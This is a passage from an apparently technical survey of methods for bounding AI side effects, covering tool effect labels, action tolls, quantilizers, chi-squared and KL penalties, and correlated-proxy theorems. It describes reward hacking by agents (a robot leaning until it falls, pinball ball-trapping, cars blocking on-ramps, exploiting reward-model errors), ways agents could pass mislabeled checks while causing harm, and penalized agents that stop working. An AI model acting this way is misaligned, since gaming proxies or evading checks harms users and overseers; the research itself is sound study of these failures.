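In the SafeLife experiments, compressing each image to one number still left a penalty that protected many of the green cells. However, the encoder was trained without the task reward. It learned to reconstruct images that the agent had collected by moving at random, and those images included green cells. Training an encoder by bisimulation on the task reward would not require it to represent green cells that did not affect the rewarded ones. A designer who reused such an encoder to save computation could lose the protection without any change in task performance.

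### Labels on tools and prices on actions

Agents built on language models act mostly by calling tools, such as a program that sends email. Two proposals from 2026 protect people by describing what these calls do.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office called EffectWorld. Each tool has a label saying whether it computes something without touching the office's data, reads data, writes data in a way the agent can later correct, or does something irreversible. It also lists the resources that the tool reads and writes. A program replays the agent's calls and checks three rules against the labels:

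- The user has confirmed every irreversible action.
- The agent never repeats a write that would have a further effect the second time.
- The agent reads data before changing it.

The rules refer to types of effect, so they apply equally to a calendar and an online shop. They do not require a person to judge each case.

Training on this material raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 53 to 99 percent on familiar kinds of office tasks, and from 74 to 83 percent in a shop whose tools it had never used. The habit of asking for confirmation transferred less well. Models that never received the labels had learned to associate confirmation with particular tool names, and adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only slightly with unfamiliar tools.

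The rules also depend on someone labeling the tools correctly. Kovalenko and Redchych count sending an email as irreversible because the recipients have read it, although the mailbox only gains a message. A designer who thought only about the mailbox would call it an ordinary write, and the program would accept emails that nobody had confirmed. If a tool for moving a meeting also notifies everyone invited, but its label covers only the calendar entry, an agent could send a hundred people the wrong time and still pass every check.

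In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) proposes that software assign each action a toll, much as an insurer sets a premium. The toll is the estimated risk of the action minus the risk of a safer substitute that the contract fixes in advance, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The agent starts with a budget, and the software carries out an action only if a cautious upper estimate of its toll fits within what remains. Otherwise it blocks the action, uses the substitute or asks a person. With a budget of 100 and upper estimates of 60, 30 and 20, the first two actions go ahead and leave 10, which is too little for the third.

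Chen proves that if all the upper estimates are high enough with probability 1 − δ, the tolls of the executed actions stay within the budget with at least that probability. An agent also cannot reduce its total toll by splitting a large payment into smaller ones within the same boundary, such as one company, one period and one type of action.

The guarantee covers only actions that the agent cannot quickly and cheaply undo and that change "contractually designated external state components," such as ledgers, databases and messages to third parties. An action that affects none of these components has no toll. Even for the designated components, the budget limits estimated risk, not actual losses.

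In both proposals, anything missing from the list counts as harmless. Designers could reverse this default by treating every unlabeled tool as irreversible, much as Zhang and colleagues treat unknown features as locked. This would not help when a label lists only some of a tool's effects.

### Blocked tasks, questions and inaction

Strict limits can prevent useful work. If something other than the robot can change a locked feature, Zhang and colleagues' linear program may have no solution. For instance, if rain may leak through the roof and wet the carpet whatever the robot does, no policy can guarantee that the carpet stays unchanged.

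A more complete model gives the planner more to protect, but it also makes this problem worse. A sufficiently detailed model would include the robot's wheel wear and battery charge, so every plan would change something. Someone has to decide that plans may change such features, and each of those decisions could be wrong. Weld and Etzioni recognize that some loss is unavoidable and that the amount matters. They suggest constraints that minimize an agent's use of a resource, but note that the planner might then have to examine every plan.

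Penalties can also stop an agent from doing its task. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can no longer earn auxiliary reward. The penalty for the last step is therefore λ, and the agent receives 1 − λ for reaching the goal, so it never does this when λ is above 1. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving when the researchers raised the penalty far enough. Designers can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, but this isn't evidence that the remaining side effects are mild.

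Asking people takes their time and requires them to understand what they are permitting. With ten relevant features, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm has to solve up to 2^10 = 1,024 planning problems before it can choose a question. Klassen and colleagues mention the alternative of generating a varied set of plans and letting a person pick the best. Comparing whole plans may be easier than judging features one at a time, but the person still needs to know what each plan would damage.

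None of these methods deals well with harm from inaction, which Asimov's rule also forbids. Suppose a pipe is leaking in the office and a robot could close the valve. Attainable utility preservation never penalizes waiting, because its formula compares waiting with itself. It does penalize closing the valve if that keeps the building usable and so increases what the robot could later achieve. A robot that treats the valve as an unknown feature will not touch it without permission.

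Weld and Etzioni considered extending their constraints to other people's actions, so that an agent would also stop a user from deleting valuable files, but they saw several difficulties. The agent does not know what other people are trying to do, so it might tidy up while someone is still working. Users would probably find the interventions extremely annoying. An agent responsible for every harm it could prevent might also turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for danger.

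## Limits on how far behavior may depart from a trusted policy

Every method in the previous section needed someone to describe what to protect, whether as locked features, other agents' goals or labels on tools. Another family of guarantees starts from a trusted policy whose harm is accepted as tolerable, such as the way people already do a job, and limits how far the agent may depart from it. The resulting bounds hold for every harm function, so nobody has to describe what to protect.

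### Choosing at random from the best few

Cross and colleagues mention the quantilizer as a way to limit optimization. Jessica Taylor proposed it while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and an agent that maximizes its objective. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by the stated objective, keeps the best fraction q of the trusted distribution, and picks at random from that fraction.

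Suppose an office has records of 1,000 deliveries by human couriers, and a robot can repeat any of them. The stated objective is speed. With q = 0.05, the robot picks at random from the 50 fastest. In two of the 1,000 deliveries, the courier's cart crushed a cable under a mat and nobody noticed. If each of those counts as a harm of 1, the couriers' expected harm per delivery is 2/1,000 = 0.002. At worst, both are among the 50 fastest, and the robot's expected harm is 2/50 = 0.04. A planner that always repeats the single fastest delivery might crush the cable every time.

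The general argument is just as short. Let T(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and P(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding everything outside the best fraction q and rescaling the rest multiplies no probability by more than 1/q, so P(a) ≤ T(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by the harm h(a), which is at least 0, and adding up over all actions gives

Σ P(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ T(a) h(a).

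The designer only needs good reason to believe that the trusted distribution's average harm is small, and does not need to know h.

No other way of choosing actions achieves more of the stated objective than a quantilizer with the same guarantee. If some action had a probability above T(a)/q, a harm function that is positive only for that action would violate the bound. Each action's probability can therefore be at most T(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the most stated value within these limits because it gives the best action its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

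The cap also applies to actions that would cause harm through other agents. For example, an agent that only aims for a "good enough" result might build a powerful maximizer to get it. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to do this as the people it imitates.

Sampling is a simple way to get the same protection. If the robot draws 20 actions from the trusted distribution and takes the best, no action becomes more than 20 times as likely, because each draw adds at most T(a) to its probability. This requires many draws when q is very small. A commenter on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

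### Ten choices in a row

MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a robot must place ten boxes, each on the left or the right side of a corridor. People choose sides at random, and the right side is slightly quicker. A robot that applies q = 0.5 to each box separately chooses from the better half of the distribution, which is always the right side. If ten boxes on the right block a fire exit, the robot always blocks it, while people would do so with probability 1/2^10 = 1/1,024.

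Each choice at q = 0.5 can double the probability of an action, so ten successive choices can multiply the probability of a whole sequence by 1,024. If the choices did not affect one another and the total harm were the sum of separate harms from each box, the total could at most double. But a designer who has not identified the harm can't know that it adds up this way.

The robot can avoid the compounding by ranking complete arrangements of all ten boxes and applying q = 0.5 once. Any arrangement then becomes at most twice as likely, so the robot blocks the exit with probability at most 2 in 1,024.

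### Unseen benefits and unseen harms

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens when the stated objective omits benefits as well as harms. Suppose the omitted part of people's true reward is never more than c, and its average under the trusted distribution is at least −k. Carey's extension of Taylor's theorem shows that its average under the quantilizer is at least

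−k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

When c = 0 there are only harms, and the bound is the same as the earlier one. With k = 0.002, q = 0.05 and c = 1, the limit on the loss rises from 0.04 to 19.04. The couriers may do a lot of harm that is nearly cancelled by the good they do, such as stopping to help lost visitors. The fastest deliveries could include most of the harm and none of the help. A designer should therefore check how much harm the trusted policy does without subtracting any benefits.

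Carey also shows that the possible loss is unlimited if the agent ever takes an action that has zero probability under the trusted distribution. Many learning methods maximize a weighted sum of reward and similarity to human demonstrations. Such a method has no guaranteed limit on its loss if it settles on a single action from a continuous range, such as one exact steering angle, because that action can have zero probability under the trusted distribution.

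Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary learning agent leaned until it fell over. In another, an agent playing pinball could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want.

The quantilizers did better than the ordinary learning agents on all three tasks. They did substantially better than plain imitation of the human demonstrations only on the hopping robot task with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two tasks. Pinball was one of these two, and it was the only task where the theorem's assumptions held. The networks only approximated true quantilizers, but these results are better evidence for staying close to human behavior than for quantilizing it.

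### Limiting where the agent spends its time

For an agent that acts over many steps, designers can instead compare occupancy measures. The occupancy measure μ_π(s, a) is the discounted share of time that policy π spends taking action a in state s. It equals x(s, a) from the previous section multiplied by 1 − γ, so that the shares add up to 1. The policy's expected harm per step is Σ μ_π(s, a) h(s, a).

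The chi-squared divergence measures how far these shares are from those of the trusted policy T:

χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_T)² / μ_T.

Dividing by μ_T makes it expensive to spend time in situations that the trusted policy rarely enters.

A bound on harm follows in two steps. Let h̄ be the trusted policy's average harm. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so subtracting h̄ from h everywhere does not affect the difference between the policies:

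harm of π − harm of T = Σ (μ_π − μ_T)(h − h̄).

Now write each term as (μ_π − μ_T)/√μ_T times √μ_T (h − h̄). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products is at most the square root of the first factors' summed squares times the square root of the second factors' summed squares. The first of these is √χ². The second is the standard deviation of h under the trusted policy, written σ_T(h). Therefore

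harm of π − harm of T ≤ σ_T(h) × √χ².

For example, if the trusted policy spends 1 percent of its time causing a harm of 1, its average harm is 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.1. A policy whose χ² divergence from the trusted policy is 0.25 can add at most about 0.1 × √0.25 = 0.05, for a total of about 0.06.

A finite limit on χ² fully protects any feature that the trusted policy never disturbs. Suppose the coffee robot's trusted policy always uses Glide and never scuffs the floor. Its harm is then always 0, so the average and standard deviation are both 0, and every policy with a finite χ² also causes no harm, even if the harm from a scuffed floor, c, is 1,000. A policy that uses Move even occasionally spends time where μ_T is 0, which makes χ² infinite. Nobody has to declare the floor off limits, and no reward can justify scuffing it, whereas a large enough reward could under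 attainable utility preservation.

A χ² limit protects less against rare harms. Suppose the trusted policy causes a harm of 1 in one of every 10,000 steps. The average harm is 0.0001, but the standard deviation is about 0.01, so with χ² = 0.25 the bound is about 0.0051, or 51 times the trusted policy's average. In a problem with only one choice, a quantilizer with q = 0.8 also keeps χ² to at most 1/q − 1 = 0.25, but it can multiply the average harm by at most 1.25. Its bound is tighter because it caps the increase in every action's probability, while a χ² limit constrains only an average over actions.

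### Rewards that correlate under the trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this kind of argument to identify when pursuing a flawed reward still improves the true one. They assume that the stated and true rewards have correlation r > 0 across the states and actions the trusted policy visits. In one example, the true goal is to shorten commutes and the stated reward is the average speed of traffic. Under ordinary human driving, commutes tend to be shorter when average speed is higher.

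Measure each gain over the trusted policy in standard deviations of that reward under the trusted policy. Their theorem is that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ stated gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ],

provided the new policy never does anything that the trusted policy never does. The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz step above to the standardized stated reward minus r times the standardized true reward. The variance of that difference is 1 − r².

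Suppose r = 0.8 and χ² = 1. A stated gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375. With a stated gain of 0.5, the lower bound is −0.125, so the true reward may have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the agent to maximize the stated reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². They also show that in some problems the guaranteed gain is never above zero, even though a better policy exists. In those problems, an agent that maximized the guarantee would do no better than to keep to the trusted policy.

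The correlation is a poor guide to harms the trusted policy never causes. If the true reward is the stated reward minus the harm from scuffing the floor, and the trusted policy never scuffs it, the two rewards are identical wherever that policy goes, so their correlation is 1 and the formula sets the penalty to zero. The only protection is then the condition that the agent never does anything new, which the designer has to enforce separately.

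The researchers tested the penalty in four realistic settings, as well as a small grid world:

- In traffic, a few autonomous cars that maximized average speed blocked the on-ramps, so that the highway flowed freely while other drivers waited.
- In a simulated pandemic, the stated reward omitted the political cost of restrictions.
- In glucose control, the stated reward emphasized the cost of insulin over the patient's health.
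- In language-model training, a small reward model stood in for a larger and more reliable one.

The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. It includes results for the usual penalty in language-model training, which compares only the choice of actions. This penalty is based on the KL divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions.

| Setting | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
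|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

In the language-model setting, each answer counts as one choice, so comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy. For every method, the researchers report the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A designer who does not know the true reward could not choose the penalty strength this way.

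Comparing actions alone can miss large changes in where the agent ends up. Suppose a robot has a 1 percent chance per step of entering a damaged state that it can never leave, and a new policy raises this to 2 percent. The KL divergence between the two choices is only about 0.004. Yet with γ = 0.99, the discounted share of time in the damaged state rises from 50 to 66 percent. In the glucose setting, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on average differences between actions can guarantee an improvement.

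### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the stated one. They find that the true gain, in the same units as before, is at least

r × stated gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (stated gain)²).

With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a stated gain of 0.9, this guarantees 0.46 instead of 0.375. The improvement comes from subtracting the part of the divergence that the stated gain requires.

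As before, the guarantee covers only what the trusted policy sometimes does. Elsewhere, the worst reward can be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with the earlier method still entered situations that the trusted policy never enters. That method estimates the divergence with a neural network that learns to tell the two policies' behavior apart, and the network had received too little training. With more training, the agents entered these situations substantially less often.

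Liu and colleagues also tested the agents on rewards with features absent from training, such as the political cost in the pandemic setting. The new method's worst-case score barely fell. A variant that assumed a known list of relevant features lost some of its advantage because the list was now wrong. However, the scores exclude any run that entered a situation the trusted policy never visits, and the researchers report the frequency of such situations separately. In the pandemic and glucose settings the network detected none, though they say it may have failed to recognize them. An agent could therefore do something new and harmful without affecting its worst-case score.

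### How hidden features come back in

All these calculations depend on a description of the state. If the description merges states that differ in some feature, the measured divergence can be smaller than the true one, but never larger. Suppose the trusted policy spends shares t₁ and t₂ of its time in two situations and the agent spends p₁ and p₂. Then

(p₁ + p₂ − t₁ − t₂)² / (t₁ + t₂) ≤ (p₁ − t₁)²/t₁ + (p₂ − t₂)²/t₂.

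The left side is what the merged situation contributes to χ², and the right side is what the two original situations contribute separately. Extra time in one situation can cancel missing time in the other when they are merged.

The varnished corridors from the section on the 2016 theorem show how much this can hide. Human couriers look at the floor and take the dry corridor. Each corridor is equally likely to be the wet one, so over many days the couriers go left half of the time. The robot, whose state does not include the varnish, also goes left half of the time. The two policies therefore have identical occupancy measures in the abstract model, and χ² is 0. But the robot ruins the floor on half of its trips, and the couriers never do. If the state included the varnish, χ² would be infinite.

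A cap on action probabilities can cover hidden features. The probability of a complete sequence of events is a product of two kinds of factor: the agent's probability of each action given what it has observed, and the world's probability of each response. If two policies act in the same world, the responses have the same probabilities under both, even when they involve features that appear in no model. Only the actions' probabilities differ. If the agent never makes an action more than M times as likely as the trusted policy would after the same observations, then after n steps

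probability under the agent ≤ Mⁿ × probability under the trusted policy.

Expected harm is therefore at most Mⁿ times the trusted policy's, for every harm function of the whole sequence.

The problem compounds with the number of steps, as it did with the boxes. With M = 1.1, the allowance is 2.6 after 10 steps but about 13,800 after 100. To keep the allowance at 20 over 100 steps, M could be at most about 1.03, which leaves the agent little room to improve on the trusted policy at any single step.

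Choosing among complete plans avoids this. If the robot draws 20 fixed plans from the trusted policy and carries out the best, the allowance is 20 however long the plans are. But a robot following a fixed plan cannot react to what happens along the way. A language model can write 20 answers and show the user only the best, but an agent that sends emails cannot try 20 courses of action and undo 19 of them.

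The trusted policy must also act on the same observations as the agent. A program that copies the couriers without seeing the varnish goes left or right at random. With M = 1, the robot would have to behave exactly like this program, and both would ruin the floor on half of their trips. A designer using this bound therefore has to test the program itself, since the people it copies may be safe only because they see more.

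### Rare but extreme errors

Language-model developers often train a model to maximize a learned reward while penalizing its KL divergence from the model they started with. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this can fail when the reward has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. The KL divergence from T to P is

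Σ P(a) log(P(a)/T(a)).

Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the starting model, and that these extreme rewards are all errors. A new policy could raise the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. Raising the chance of a reward above 100,000 to one in ten thousand also adds at least about 10, with a divergence of only 0.0024. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward distribution, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence close to zero, while the model is no more useful than before.

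The same mathematics applies to harm. If harm is heavy-tailed under the trusted policy, a small KL divergence from that policy does not limit the expected harm.

From the first example to the second, the KL divergence falls but χ² rises from about 100,000 to about 10 million, so a chi-squared penalty would increase. But the chi-squared bound requires the harm to have a finite standard deviation under the trusted policy, which some heavy-tailed harms do not have. The quantilizer's bound requires only a finite average.

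But limiting harm does not ensure that the agent achieves anything. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that, much like a quantilizer, picks at random from the actions with a reward above some threshold. If the errors in the reward are independent of true utility and have sufficiently heavier tails, then as the threshold rises, the average true utility returns to what it was with no threshold, because almost all the top-ranked actions rank highly due to errors.

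Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text with an unusually high reward. Using the best example in 1 percent of answers would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13, so a large departure from the trusted policy would have gained little reward. Light-tailed errors do not rule out failure, because the favorable theorem also assumes that errors are independent of true utility. The researchers think this assumption fails in practice, and that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on flawed rewards has worked so far.

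### What the trusted policy has to supply

These bounds are calculated by multiplying or adding to the harm the trusted policy already causes. If human couriers cause a harm of size 1 in 5 percent of deliveries, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 may cause it in every delivery. Designers also have to estimate the trusted policy's harm, which is difficult for the rare and unnoticed harms that make this approach attractive. In the example of 1,000 deliveries, the bound of 0.04 was correct, but nobody in the office could have calculated it without finding the crushed cable.

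The estimate can also go out of date. Suppose the office installs glass display cases along a corridor. People would steer around them, but the deliveries were recorded before the cases went in. A robot that repeats one of the 50 fastest deliveries still causes at most 20 times the harm of repeating a recorded delivery at random, but the harm of a random repeat is no longer 0.002, and someone would have to measure it again.

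The robots themselves can change the circumstances. If a hundred of them choose from the same 50 deliveries, they may crowd a corridor that the couriers never filled. Each robot stays within its own limit, but when a harm depends on all of them together, their allowances multiply, as they did for the ten boxes.

Finally, limits on harm also limit what the agent can achieve. The inequality P(a) ≤ T(a)/q applies to brilliant actions as well as disastrous ones. If people solve a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 solves it at most 20 times in a million. For it to succeed half of the time, q must be at most two in a million, which raises the limit on harm to at least 500,000 times the trusted policy's harm. If the solution requires something people have never done, the agent can't find it at any q above zero. In Laidlaw and colleagues' pandemic setting, the best penalty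 they tried closed only about a fifth of the gap between the trusted policy and one trained on the true reward.
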